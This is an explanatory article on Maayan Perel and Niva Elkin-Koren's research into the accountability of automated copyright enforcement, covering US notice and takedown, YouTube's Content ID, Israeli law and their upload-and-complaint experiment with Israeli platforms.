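# Accountability in Automated Copyright Enforcement: The Research of Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren at the Haifa Center for Law and Technology

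## How copyright enforcement moved from courts to software

Automated copyright enforcement is the use of software to find, block or remove online material that allegedly infringes copyright. Rights holders who wanted to force a copy out of circulation once had to persuade a judge. Now they usually send a notice to the platform, the online service that hosts the material or links to it, and the platform takes it down. The great majority of these disputes never reach a court. Programs send the notices in bulk, and on the largest platforms other programs act on them with little or no human review. Legal scholars call this algorithmic enforcement.

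Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren studied the move from courts to software at the Haifa Center for Law and Technology, a research centre in the University of Haifa's law faculty. Elkin-Koren was the Center's founding director from 2003 to 2019, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*, and moved to Tel Aviv University in 2020. She had worked on copyright and democracy since her Stanford doctorate in the 1990s. Perel earned her first law degree at Haifa and a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2014. She wrote mainly on patents before this project and later joined the law faculty of Netanya Academic College.

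Their joint project began under the title *Challenging The Black Box*, which Perel also used for a talk in Pennsylvania in July 2015. Its premise was that the public does not know what platforms remove, who decides, or how to influence the decision. The project produced two articles. "Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement" (2016) judges enforcement by its transparency, due process and public oversight. "Black Box Tinkering" (2017) is named after a method of studying a hidden system by feeding it chosen inputs and recording what it does.

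### One video under section 512

Before the internet, publishers, broadcasters and their insurers decided what reached the public, and they based those decisions, however imperfectly, on what copyright law allowed. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, argues that the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 loosened the link between copyright law and such decisions. The Act created safe harbours, which protect online services from liability for their users' infringements if the services meet set conditions. The best-known condition of the safe harbour for hosts, in section 512(c), is notice and takedown.

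Suppose a user uploads a film review containing two minutes of clips. The host has no duty to check it, because the safe harbour does not depend on monitoring. But the host must have a policy for terminating repeat infringers, act promptly on infringements it knows about, and not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

The film studio then sends a notice, in which it must identify the film, give the video's location, and state a good-faith belief that neither the copyright owner nor the law authorises the use. The host must "expeditiously" remove the video or disable access to it, and take reasonable steps to tell the uploader promptly.

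An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. Elkin-Koren (2016), in *The New Frontiers Of User Rights*, lists what it must contain:

- a signature
- the identity of the removed material and its former location
- a statement under penalty of perjury that the uploader believes in good faith that the removal was mistaken
- the uploader's name, address and telephone number
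- consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court

The host forwards this to the studio and must put the video back after ten to fourteen days unless the studio reports by then that it has sued.

The host faces unequal risks in the same sequence. If it ignores a valid notice, it loses the safe harbour for that video. If a court then holds it liable, statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 for wilful infringement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). But a host that removes a lawful video in good faith is exempt from liability for the mistake. The host would therefore gain almost nothing from studying the review and correctly concluding that it was fair use (use that the law permits without a licence), and it could owe large damages if that conclusion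 were wrong.

The later steps also favor removal. Notifying the uploader takes the host very little effort, and search engines need not do even that, since they usually have no relationship with the person whose page they drop. The counter-notice rule leaves the uploader to do the work of objecting. The host can keep the video down during the waiting period while the other two parties decide whether to pursue the dispute, and it never has to judge the merits. Elkin-Koren concludes that the law encourages platforms to remove material without exercising discretion over the substance of the claim.

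These rules affected John McCain's presidential campaign in 2008, when YouTube took down several of its advertisements over brief snippets of debate footage. The campaign had what Sag considers a compelling fair use argument, but nowhere to make it. Its lawyer pleaded with YouTube that "10 days can be a lifetime in a political campaign," but the advertisements came back after ten days.

McCain's campaign was unusual in filing a counter-notice, which very few users do. Elkin-Koren attributes the low number of counter-notices to recipients often lacking both the details of the allegation and the legal knowledge to answer it. The low number is therefore poor evidence that the notices are accurate.

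Users also gain from the platforms' indifference to copyright law. Sag gives the example of an unlicensed karaoke version of a Taylor Swift song, which went up on YouTube without anyone asking about a licence. A traditional distributor would very likely have stopped it. He sees no easy way to weigh the speech that the safe harbours made possible against the speech that bad notices have suppressed.

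### Robots on both sides

In 1998, Congress described notice and takedown as a refinement of a cooperative process already in use. Rights holders have since automated their part by hiring firms whose programs search the web for apparent copies and send the notices. One such firm, MarkMonitor, sent the internet access provider Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, according to the Supreme Court in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

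Fifteen years ago, Google's search engine handled about 250,000 takedown notices in a year. In 2025 it processed over five billion removal requests, or more than 13 million a day, as TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy and copyright, reported in *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Most of the recent surge came from a single sender, Link-Busters. The number of requests overstates how much material was removed, since Google had never indexed many of the reported addresses and so had nothing to remove.

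Platforms run the second layer of enforcement. Some use upload filtering, which checks material as it arrives, before anyone has complained. Lawyers call such arrangements "DMCA-plus" because platforms and rights holders agree on them privately and they go beyond what Section 512 requires.

Content ID, YouTube's matching system, is the largest well-documented example. A rights holder with access to the system supplies a reference file, such as a recording of a song. The software turns the file into a fingerprint, a string of characters that represents the content, and compares it with a fingerprint of each video that users upload. When the two match, the system follows the rights holder's instructions. The rights holder can block the video, mute its sound, run advertisements on it and collect the revenue, or track its viewing figures, and can give different instructions for different regions.

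The result is a Content ID claim, which Google's *Learn about Content ID claims* distinguishes from a legal removal request and from a copyright strike against the uploader's account. An uploader who objects to a claim uses YouTube's dispute process rather than a counter-notice, which is for removals under the statute.

The central issue in *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc.*, a lawsuit over classic Mexican films, was what a match proves. The films' owner argued that once it had reported one copy, YouTube knew about all the others through its matching technology and had to remove them too. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit disagreed. It observed that a matching video may be fair use, or that the uploader may be a licensee or a subsidiary of the copyright owner. A Content ID product manager had testified, "I don't think the system has the capacity to determine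 potential infringement."

Better fingerprint matching would find more copies, but it would not determine whether a use is fair. US courts decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. A fingerprint can help show how much was taken, but not why someone took it or whether anyone would watch the clip instead of buying the film. Two minutes of a film can produce the same match in a critic's review and in a pirated upload.

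YouTube avoided a duty to remove every match because a match does not establish infringement. This still leaves users in an awkward position, because YouTube will block a video based on a match if a Content ID partner has told it to.

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's account of the company's latest transparency report. That is nearly seven million a day and 14% more than in 2024. Content ID accounts for roughly 99% of all copyright claims on the site. Few organisations have access to it. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, 4,564 users made the claims that year, an average of about 480,000 each.

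Most of these claims leave the video online. Rights holders chose to monetise over 90% of them in the second half of 2023, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. Elkin-Koren argued in 2016 that algorithmic enforcement had reversed the default of copyright: material used to be available unless someone proved infringement, and now whatever the software detects is unavailable unless the owner authorises it. The second half of that argument overstates what usually happens for YouTube viewers. It is more accurate for uploaders, because their videos stay online only when the rights holder prefers advertising revenue to blocking them.

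Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims from that half-year, and over 65% of the disputes ended in their favour. Van der Sar (2026) describes the same pattern for last year in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Neither percentage is an error rate, because the people who dispute claims are presumably those with the best case, and Google also counts claims that lapsed because the claimant did not answer in time as wins for the uploader.

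### Whether platforms still need to obey notices

The threat of liability for users' infringements drove this shift to software, and on 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed that liability. Record companies had won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox for continuing to serve subscribers whom MarkMonitor had repeatedly flagged in its notices. All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

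The record companies objected that this would leave the safe harbour without a purpose. The Supreme Court replied that the safe harbour is a defence and does not create liability. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence." In her view, access providers no longer have any realistic reason to act on notices.

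Cox supplied connections, however, while hosts store and display the material itself. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make suits against social media and e-commerce platforms harder too, and suggests that Congress watch whether services stop following the safe-harbour rules. The first decisions on hosts conflict. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let a photographer's company pursue Twitter for allegedly ignoring notices about 111 photographs, though the claims over 38 of them came too late. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026) explains in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* that the judge avoided *Cox* by treating Twitter's failure to act on the notices as direct infringement, meaning infringement by Twitter itself. She also let the contributory claim go ahead, distinguishing *Cox* in a footnote.

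Goldman thinks the judge had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled, and that the appeals court could reverse every part of it. In June 2026, another California federal court, in a case against YouTube, rejected the argument that refusing takedown requests amounts to direct infringement.

A host that ignores a notice therefore has a better defence than it had a year ago, but that defence may still fail. The host may also still face vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not address and which applies to a service that profits directly from infringement it could stop. The ruling made refusing a notice less risky, but removing lawful material in good faith is as safe as before, so large hosts seem unlikely to stop obeying notices because of it. The volumes for 2025 all predate the decision, so they cannot show whether hosts have changed their behaviour in response.

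### The Israeli variant

Perel and Elkin-Koren did their fieldwork in Israel, where the law pressured platforms to remove material but lacked most of the procedure of a notice-and-takedown statute. Israel had no such statute when Elkin-Koren described its law in 2016. Its courts held platforms liable if they knowingly contributed to a user's infringement, a theory close to the one the US Supreme Court rejected in *Cox*. The platform had to have actual knowledge; reason to suspect was not enough. A notice could supply that knowledge, so a platform that left the material up after receiving one risked liability.

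No Israeli statute specified what a takedown notice must contain, required the platform to notify the uploader, allowed the uploader to file a counter-notice, or set a date for restoring removed material. Google, as an American company, applied the US procedure to notices about Israeli websites, but local hosts had no such procedure to follow.

The two countries are much closer on fair use. Israel inherited Britain's Copyright Act of 1911, which allowed "fair dealing" only for purposes on a closed list. In 1993, the Israeli Supreme Court considered a satirical work that used Donald Duck. The court interpreted "criticism", one of the listed purposes, to include satire, and used the four American factors to test whether the use was fair. It ruled against the satirist because the use was commercial and might harm Disney economically. The Copyright Act of 2007, in force since May 2008, replaced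 the closed list with an open one. Section 19 permits fair use for purposes "such as" research, criticism, quotation and journalistic reporting, and requires courts to consider factors very similar to the American ones. Some Israeli courts have added a requirement that the user credit the original author.

Israeli uploaders had a broad right to fair use but hardly anywhere to invoke it outside court. If a platform removed material when it received a notice, the matter ended before anyone considered fair use. To study how often Israeli platforms did this, the Haifa researchers uploaded their own material and then sent the platforms complaints about it.

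## What accountability requires and why enforcement falls short

Uploading material and complaining about it could show what Israeli platforms did, but not whether they had done anything wrong. A shop can refuse to stock a film without explaining itself. Perel and Elkin-Koren, in *Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement*, argue that a platform removing a video owes the public more than that. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

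1. Platforms now both enforce copyright law and adjudicate disputes about it.
2. The few platforms with this power are private businesses that maximise profit and may be biased.
3. Their decisions shape what the public can see and discuss.
4. Platforms should therefore have to justify those decisions and answer for them.

The first premise had support outside Haifa. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2017) quotes an April 2016 submission by Annemarie Bridy and Daphne Keller to the US Copyright Office. They wrote that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act had moved billions of disputes about online speech out of the courts and into a "privatized system of adjudication." They also thought Congress had good reason to create this system, given the scale of infringement.

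"Adjudication" may overstate what a host does when it obeys every valid notice, even if that usually settles the dispute. The word fits filters better, since someone has to decide how close a match must be before the software blocks a video. Elkin-Koren reports that Google also penalizes sites that attract many removal requests by moving them towards the bottom of its search results, under a ranking system it revised in 2014. Accusations against some of a site's pages can therefore reduce traffic to the rest.

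Platforms can have a financial reason to keep material up as well as to remove it. YouTube, for example, earns advertising revenue from videos that stay up. But its commercial interests can still differ from the balance that copyright law strikes between owners and users. Elkin-Koren notes that platforms had also become publishers and producers, with YouTube and Amazon investing in their own films, so a platform may be handling complaints between its users and its business partners. Sag makes the related point that the design of enforcement software reflects policy choices by platforms and rights holders.

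Elkin-Koren supports the third premise with examples. YouTube removed a series of videos rebutting *House of Numbers*, a film that argues that HIV-positive people should stop taking their medication. It also removed several videos by the satirical show *Fitnah* after a complaint from Rotana, a state-funded Saudi television channel. Her example of *India's Daughter*, a documentary about a gang rape, is weaker because YouTube took down copies at the request of the BBC, whose own broadcast was apparently their source. The first two examples show that a copyright complaint can silence criticism, but not how often this happens. Elkin-Koren says that the overall extent of wrongful removal is unknown.

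Perel and Elkin-Koren define accountability as the extent to which decision makers must justify their choices, answer for their actions and bear responsibility for their failures and wrongdoing. US law had largely removed hosts' responsibility for their failures by exempting them from liability for good-faith mistakes.

### Transparency, due process and public oversight

The 2016 article uses transparency, due process and public oversight as its criteria for accountability. A transparent platform would disclose what leads it to block a video and whether a person or a program decided, and would keep records that outsiders could check. In 2016, Google published data on requests to remove search results, and hosts following the US statute told uploaders about removals. Neither practice revealed how a filter decided what to block. Keller and Leerssen write in *Facts and Where to Find Them* that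 reliable information about removal systems was hard to find for many years.

Accountability requires more than transparency, though Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017) observe in *Black Box Tinkering* that people often use the two words interchangeably. A platform could publish every rule it applies and still give a wrongly accused uploader no way to get a video back.

Due process requires that an uploader know the accusation and have a realistic chance to answer it, and that someone without a stake in the outcome then decide whether the use was lawful. In 2016, the main procedure available was the counter-notice, which an uploader can send only after the removal. Elkin-Koren describes the process as long, with a high burden of proof, and says it does little to deter rights holders from sending notices in bulk. Platforms that filtered voluntarily often had no procedure for claiming fair use. *Challenging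 The Black Box*, an early outline of the project, warned that without adequate review nobody could promptly correct a restriction on lawful material.

Public oversight means someone outside the platform can examine its decisions as a whole and press for changes. *Black Box Tinkering* compares Google to a private administrative agency. A US government agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, while a platform can change its matching software without telling anyone. Courts could review individual removals only when somebody sued, and section 512 gave no public body the job of checking the rest.

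### Lenz v. Universal

In 2007, Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second home video to YouTube that showed her two toddlers dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy." Universal, which represented Prince's copyright, sent a takedown notice, and YouTube removed the video and told Lenz. She sent two counter-notices before YouTube restored it. She then sued Universal under section 512(f), which makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing.

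Lenz at least knew about the removal, but the public learned how Universal had chosen her video only because she sued. The court's opinion describes an assistant in Universal's legal department searching YouTube for Prince songs under guidelines that did not mention fair use. Because a person found the video, the case is evidence about notice and takedown in general more than about software, though software makes the same mistake easier to repeat.

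The procedure restored Lenz's video, but YouTube heard from her only after removing it, and she had to object twice. Nobody had to decide whether the video was fair use before YouTube took it down. As for oversight, a court examined Universal's conduct but not YouTube's decision, and the revised appeal opinion came in 2016, nearly nine years after the removal.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that fair use is "wholly authorized by law" and not merely an excuse for infringement. A rights holder must therefore consider fair use before stating in a takedown notice that it believes in good faith that the law does not authorise the use.

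The holding protects users less than it first appears to. The required belief is subjective, so a rights holder who considers fair use and sincerely reaches the wrong answer is not liable. A rights holder who gives the question only "lip service" can be liable, but the uploader has to prove what the rights holder actually believed.

The court's original opinion, from 2015, went on to suggest that software might do the considering. It called algorithms "a valid and good faith middle ground" and described a program that would pick out a video for a notice only if three conditions held:

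- the video track matched a copyrighted work
- the audio track matched the same work
- nearly the whole upload consisted of that one work

People could review the rest. Such a program would have left Lenz's video for human review, because she had filmed the footage herself. The court dropped the passage from its revised opinion, so that opinion neither approves nor forbids such programs. Elkin-Koren asks who would be accountable for a program's errors, and what rates of wrongful removal and missed infringement would be acceptable.

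### Why outsiders cannot simply check

Perel and Elkin-Koren sort the barriers to accountability into technical, legal and practical ones. The most obvious technical barrier is that platforms hide their code. Copyright law also relies on standards such as "substantial similarity," which have no fixed numerical value. To automate them, a programmer must turn them into what *Black Box Tinkering* calls "codish" thresholds. A judge who interprets such a standard normally gives reasons that others can read and challenge on appeal. A programmer's threshold may affect far more people, who may never learn what it is.

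Publishing the code would not fully solve this. The behavior of systems that learn from examples depends on their training data, and it can change after an outsider has studied them. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, notes that calls for transparency often focus on an algorithm's variables and their weights. He argues that a meaningful rule would also have to cover the training data. The problem is probably smaller for plain fingerprint matching, where the reference file and the threshold explain much of the result.

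The legal barriers make it risky or impossible for outsiders to find out how enforcement systems work. When the media company Viacom sued YouTube for infringement, it asked the court to order YouTube to hand over source code. The court refused, citing the years of work and the investment behind the code. A curious user has little hope of seeing code that a large company could not get through a lawsuit.

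Researchers can instead test a platform from the outside, but Perel and Elkin-Koren identify several laws this might break. Testing could count as unlawful computer intrusion. Bypassing a technical protection could violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumvention, which has an exception for encryption research but no obvious one for studying copyright filters. Submitting a test complaint is also a problem, because a takedown notice must come from someone authorised to act for the copyright owner.

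Platforms' terms of use add to the risk. Facebook's terms at the time prohibited anything "unlawful, misleading, malicious, or discriminatory," and a researcher who uploads a video in order to complain about it is arguably misleading the platform.

Even with open code and legal protection for researchers, practical barriers would remain. *Black Box Tinkering* describes one of them as "too much information." Platforms process millions of removals, too many to review one by one, and a large release of data may make the few important facts hard to find. Elkin-Koren considers counter-notices often impractical for individual users, also because of the volume of removals.

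### Reports, guidance and compulsory disclosure

The project team considered several ways around these barriers. *Challenging The Black Box* gives Google's Transparency Report as an example of one the market had already produced. The report lists who sent each request to remove search results, which copyright owner the sender represented, which web addresses the request targeted and how Google responded. Researchers can use it to find the busiest senders and the sites they target.

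Complaints to Google are also easier to check, because Google removes only the link and the page often stays online, where a sceptical reader can open it and judge the complaint. When a host removes a video, outsiders usually have nothing left to inspect.

But a record of what Google did with a request does not show how it judged the claim. Google also chooses what to publish and could stop. Keller and Leerssen describe disclosures growing steadily as platforms put more effort into transparency, and Google has since added totals for Content ID. Those totals count claims without showing the videos, so no one can use them to check whether a particular claim was right.

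Another option was guidance for users. The project's example is "the FCC's Fair Use Principles," which is odd because the Federal Communications Commission does not administer copyright law. Israel provides a clearer example. Elkin-Koren reports that after the country adopted fair use in 2007, a coalition of academic institutions wrote a code of best practices for education. Hebrew University and two major academic publishers later adopted the code's principles in a court-approved settlement.

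The code was useful there because the university was dealing with publishers who could negotiate. A lecturer whose video fails an automatic check may know the code well and still have nobody to argue with. Guidance can also make users more willing to send counter-notices, but they learn nothing from it about the filter.

Mandatory disclosure would take away platforms' choice of what to publish. *Black Box Tinkering* discusses a US rule that required internet access providers to disclose their network management practices, performance and commercial terms. A similar rule for copyright enforcement could require platforms to publish their matching thresholds and the results of disputes. It would still have what the essay calls a "quantity problem", because people already click "I agree" on long documents they have not read, and more disclosure would give them even more to read.

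Platforms could also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets and teach pirates how to evade the filter. Cofone and Strandberg (2026) propose a test for when algorithmic decisions should trigger disclosure despite such worries. They treat the decision maker as an agent that is supposed to serve the public but may use secrecy to serve itself. They look for signs of this in the kinds of errors it makes and in how its decisions are distributed across groups.

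That approach suits copyright filters fairly well, because a platform could report how often it blocks lawful videos without revealing how to evade the filter. But automation has let everyone skip assessing fair use, and someone would have to do that for at least a sample of the blocked videos to establish which were lawful.

### Whether a private platform owes an explanation

A platform might reply that it owes nobody an account of its decisions, because it is a private business and may carry what it likes. US constitutional law gives this objection considerable support. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2020) discuss *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2019 that the First Amendment's Free Speech Clause prohibits only the government from abridging speech. The clause can apply to a private company that acts on the government's behalf or performs "a traditional,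 exclusive public function," but running a forum for other people's speech is not such a function.

The objection has since grown stronger. According to Tech Policy Press' *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, a majority of the Supreme Court justices rejected Texas and Florida laws that would have forced social media companies to carry certain content, so legislators could not, for example, tell YouTube which videos must appear on its homepage.

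Elkin-Koren argued in 2016 that a platform that filters or removes material is in effect enforcing copyright law, though she accepted that it may also be making private choices about what to carry. YouTube would be making an editorial choice if it dropped a film review for being dull, but if it removes the same review for infringement, it is applying a public law to the reviewer, and Congress has given it a legal incentive to do so. Elkin-Koren and Perel add that handing public power to private parties has long been suspect in constitutional law. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let local coal boards set prices and wages, warning that such parties may have interests adverse to those of others in the same business.

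This answer is more convincing for notice and takedown, which Congress designed, than for Content ID, which YouTube and rights holders arranged between themselves. It also supports a more modest duty than the ones Texas and Florida imposed, because a platform can explain why it removed a video without having to put it back. But a duty to explain would still compel the platform to speak, and the platform could challenge it on that ground.

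Elkin-Koren also replies that if fair use is a right that belongs to users, courts could refuse to enforce terms of use that unfairly restrict it, and might require platforms to take it into account when they design filters. The Israeli Supreme Court has been inconsistent on whether fair use is a right. In 2012, in a case about streamed English football matches, it expressly held that it is not. In 2013, in a case about cards for decoding foreign World Cup broadcasts, it held that fair use is permitted from the outset and that there is no infringement to excuse. Later that year it said it was time for a larger panel to consider the question.

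By 2020, Elkin-Koren and Perel had come to doubt part of their own answer. Holding platforms to public standards when they enforce the law requires being able to tell when they are doing so. But platforms were using the same data, labels and learning systems to target advertising, recommend posts and remove unlawful material. A removal in the name of the law might therefore reflect commercial aims that nobody could separate from the legal ones. This makes it harder for a court to apply public standards to one part of a platform's work, and for the platform to claim that a removal was a purely private matter.

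## What the Israeli studies found

Outsiders can see whether a platform removed something, even though they may not be able to tell why. In 2013, the Haifa researchers tested whether sites where Israelis shared images and videos removed content. They chose the sites that Israeli web forums named as the most popular for file sharing, and the country's second-largest advertising company confirmed the choice. A university ethics committee approved the experiment, and the researchers told the platforms about it afterwards, according to *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue of copyright research.

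Elkin-Koren published the results in October 2016 and credited them to her work with Perel. Their joint essay on the experiment, "Black Box Tinkering", came out three months later, though a draft was already online. The experiment was part of a larger study of copyright enforcement in Israel. Elkin-Koren and Sharon Bar-Ziv had written a report on that study in Hebrew in July 2015. The data were about three years old when the articles appeared and are now thirteen years old.

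### Nine uploads and a complaint

The researchers prepared three images:

- a well-known work with a copyright notice, which they had no permission to use
- an image that infringed nothing
- an image that infringed nothing but carried a copyright notice

They also prepared six videos:

- an extract of 2 minutes 42 seconds from an original copyrighted video, which a filter like Content ID could recognise
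- a similar extract from an existing copy of that video, which such a filter might miss
- a short video that infringed nothing
- a home-made clip of a toddler singing 48 seconds of a copyrighted song, which the researchers considered clearly fair use
- a 19-second lawful video with a copyright notice
- a slideshow of lawful photographs, 3 minutes 22 seconds long, with a copyright notice and infringing music

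Some of the images differed in only one feature, so the researchers could see what a site reacted to. If a site removed the lawful image with the copyright notice and kept the one without it, the notice was probably the reason.

The researchers then followed the same steps on each site:

1. They tried to upload the material, and took a failed upload as a sign of filtering.
2. If the upload worked, they checked periodically whether the material was still there.
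3. If it was still online after 72 hours, they sent the site a notice alleging infringement and asking for its removal.
4. If the site removed it, they recorded whether the site told the uploader, gave a reason, identified the complainant and offered a way to dispute the decision.
5. They kept checking whether the material stayed down.
6. After two weeks they tried to upload it again, to see whether the site now blocked it automatically.

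Elkin-Koren does not report how the second uploads went. The other results were:

| What the sites did | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked presumably infringing material at upload | 25% | about 10% |
| Removed infringing material after a complaint | 50% | 12.5% |
| Removed non-infringing images after a complaint | – | one third |
| Removed the toddler's song after a complaint | one quarter | – |
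| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

### Inconsistent treatment

An Israeli uploader could not have predicted one site's behaviour from another's. Some sites allowed material that others blocked, and some removed anything that drew a complaint while others ignored valid complaints. Perel told a conference in 2017 that the sites removed infringing and non-infringing material alike without any specific standard, according to IPKat's *Tilting Perspectives 2017 first part* (2017).

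Elkin-Koren gives percentages but not the number of sites they are based on, which was probably small. Nine sites would fit all the figures for images. One of the nine would have blocked the infringing image at upload (11%, close to the reported 10%), and one of the remaining eight would have removed it after the complaint (12.5%). Three of the nine would have removed a lawful image, and one would have notified the uploader. As few as four sites would fit the video figures. These counts are only inferred from the percentages, and multiples of them would fit equally well.

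If there were four video sites, the quarter that removed the toddler's song was one site. In a random sample of four, one removal is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 81%, at the 95% confidence level. However, these were the popular sites rather than a random sample, so the results may describe much of what Israeli users encountered in 2013, but they cannot support an estimate for other sites or countries.

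Even a handful of sites can show that something happens. One removal of the toddler's song is enough to show that a complaint could take down material the researchers thought plainly lawful, and two sites treating the same clip differently is enough to show that practice varied.

The experiment is weaker evidence about algorithms. A failed upload suggests a filter, although it could also have a technical cause that the researchers did not detect. When a file disappeared after a complaint, an employee could just as well have read the email and deleted it. The results therefore describe how platforms enforced copyright, whether through software or staff, and only the blocked uploads suggest software.

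Israel has no notice-and-takedown statute, which probably explains some of the variation, such as most image sites' failure to inform uploaders. A common procedure would address this but would not by itself make the decisions more accurate, since every site could follow the same steps and still remove the same lawful clip.

### Lawful material taken down

The lawful images and the toddler's song tested whether a site could avoid two different mistakes. Elkin-Koren calls the lawful material "clearly non-infringing", and it was clear to the researchers because they knew where it came from. A site that receives a complaint about an unfamiliar photograph cannot tell from the image alone whether the complainant owns it. The site would have to ask the complainant for proof, or ask the uploader to respond before removing anything.

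The site could see that the clip showed a small child singing the song, but it still had to judge whether the use was fair, and no court had ruled on this clip. Even in the *Lenz* case, about a very similar home video, the appeals court did not decide that question. An ownership check would prevent the mistake with the photograph, but avoiding the one with the song would take someone willing to assess fair use.

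Bar-Ziv, who teaches law at Sapir Academic College, and Elkin-Koren examined a far larger set of complaints in *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement* (2018). They took a random sample of 9,890 takedown requests from Lumen, a public archive of such requests. Google Search received them all between May and October 2013, and they concerned pages on Israel's .il domain.

About 66% of the requests had nothing to do with copyright infringement, according to the Copyright Evidence catalogue's entry *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*. People were using the copyright form to complain about pages they considered inaccurate, defamatory or misleading. The catalogue suggests this may be because Israel lies outside the European Union's data protection regulation, and Google has a separate form for Europeans who want old information about themselves delisted. That explanation cannot be right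 for 2013, because the European court ruling that led Google to create the form came in 2014 and the regulation took effect in 2018.

A more likely reason is that copyright complaints get results. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes a recent experiment broadly similar to the Israeli one, prepared for an October 2026 conference. The researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X, formerly Twitter, and reported half under copyright law and half under the platform's policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed the images reported under copyright law far more quickly. The experiment covers one platform and does not measure wrongful removal, but it shows why someone with a different grievance might prefer to report it as infringement.

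People also do this to hide journalism. Search Engine Journal describes a false complaint made in March that removed an article and another publication's follow-up from Google's results. The complaint named an unrelated 2024 article in The Verge as the original. Another complaint, in June, named a forum post about online casinos that was a month old and no longer existed.

It is less clear how often Google complied with such requests in the Israeli sample. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2019), in *בין שתי זירות* ("Between Two Arenas"), describe its process as automatic, with no prior check of the copyright claim or of users' rights, and say that it led to the removal of legitimate material in many cases. Google says that it declines requests when it cannot find the allegedly infringing material, concludes that someone is misusing the process, or considers the use fair. Given the volume of requests,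 both accounts could be true, but a request in the sample is not proof of a removal.

Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren considered about 10% of the removals questionable and judged that about 5% of the total sample was likely non-infringing. The 5% presumably covers only requests that made a real copyright claim, since 66% of the requests were not about infringement at all. Anyone who quotes the 10% as the overall rate of wrongful removal is leaving out the most obvious misuse that the researchers found.

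Nobody filed a counter-notice during the six months, so if 5% of the requests in the sample were wrong, nearly 500 mistaken requests went unchallenged. The lack of counter-notices is almost no evidence that the requests were accurate, because search engines don't have to notify the owners of pages they delist. An owner might notice a fall in visitors and never learn the cause.

### Comparison with larger samples

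The best-known American study is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They interviewed platforms and rights holders and sampled takedown requests from more than 108 million in the Lumen archive. Those requests were mostly addressed to Google Search and dated from the same six months of 2013. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material on the page plainly did not match the work the sender named, and 28.4% raised other doubts, such as a vague description of the work or signs that the use might be fair.

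The 4.2% figure is more reliable, because a doubtful request is not necessarily mistaken. A sender can describe a film badly and still point to a pirated copy of it. The researchers also judged the requests from the documents alone, without hearing from the sender or the owner of the page. Google helped fund the work, and it has an interest in showing that rights holders send bad notices. These limitations don't make the findings wrong, but they are a reason not to repeat the common claim that nearly a third of takedown requests are invalid.

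Perel and Elkin-Koren call the American work an "observational study". It covers vastly more requests than theirs, but its researchers had to work out afterwards which ones were justified. In the upload experiment, the researchers made or chose the material themselves, so for most of it they knew whether a complaint would be justified before they made one.

Neither approach gives an error rate for today's filters. The closest recent figures are for YouTube, and they count all copyright removals, including rightful ones. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (2024) estimates that 2.17% of the videos in a sample may have been removed for copyright reasons, either by YouTube or by the uploader. Of the earlier studies it cites, one found a rate of about 1% for all uploads, and another found 15.5% for videos that are highly susceptible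 to takedown, such as parodies. The removal rate can therefore be low on average but much higher among videos that borrow from other works, which are also the most likely to depend on fair use.

Google Search has processed 15.8 billion copyright removal requests, by TorrentFreak's count. Automated senders dominate the recent requests, while the Israeli sample included many people with personal grievances, so the share of requests unrelated to copyright is probably much lower today. Even a tiny share of the five billion requests from 2025 would still be a large number of pages.

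### Infringing material left online

In the same experiment, half of the video sites and seven-eighths of the image sites did not remove infringing material after a complaint. Oddly, a larger share of image sites removed lawful images than removed the infringing one. With so few sites, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also uploaded two lawful images for each infringing one, which gave each site more opportunities to remove a lawful image by mistake.

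A site that did nothing risked liability but was not necessarily careless. It may have doubted that the complainant was authorized to act for the owner of a famous work, and it would have been right to ask about this.

The Google sample shows another kind of under-removal. In 85% of cases, the infringing material was still on the original page after Google had removed the link. Google had not failed, since it controls only the link, but rights holders had mostly made the material harder to find rather than removing it. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren add that the local hosts involved were well known to their users, who would not need a search engine to find them.

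The rights holders were mainly large foreign companies. Software accounted for 87% of the copyright requests, and Microsoft was the most active sender. These companies preferred complaining to one global search engine over pursuing many small Israeli hosts. This was a sensible use of an enforcement budget, but it did not remove the copies from the sites hosting them.

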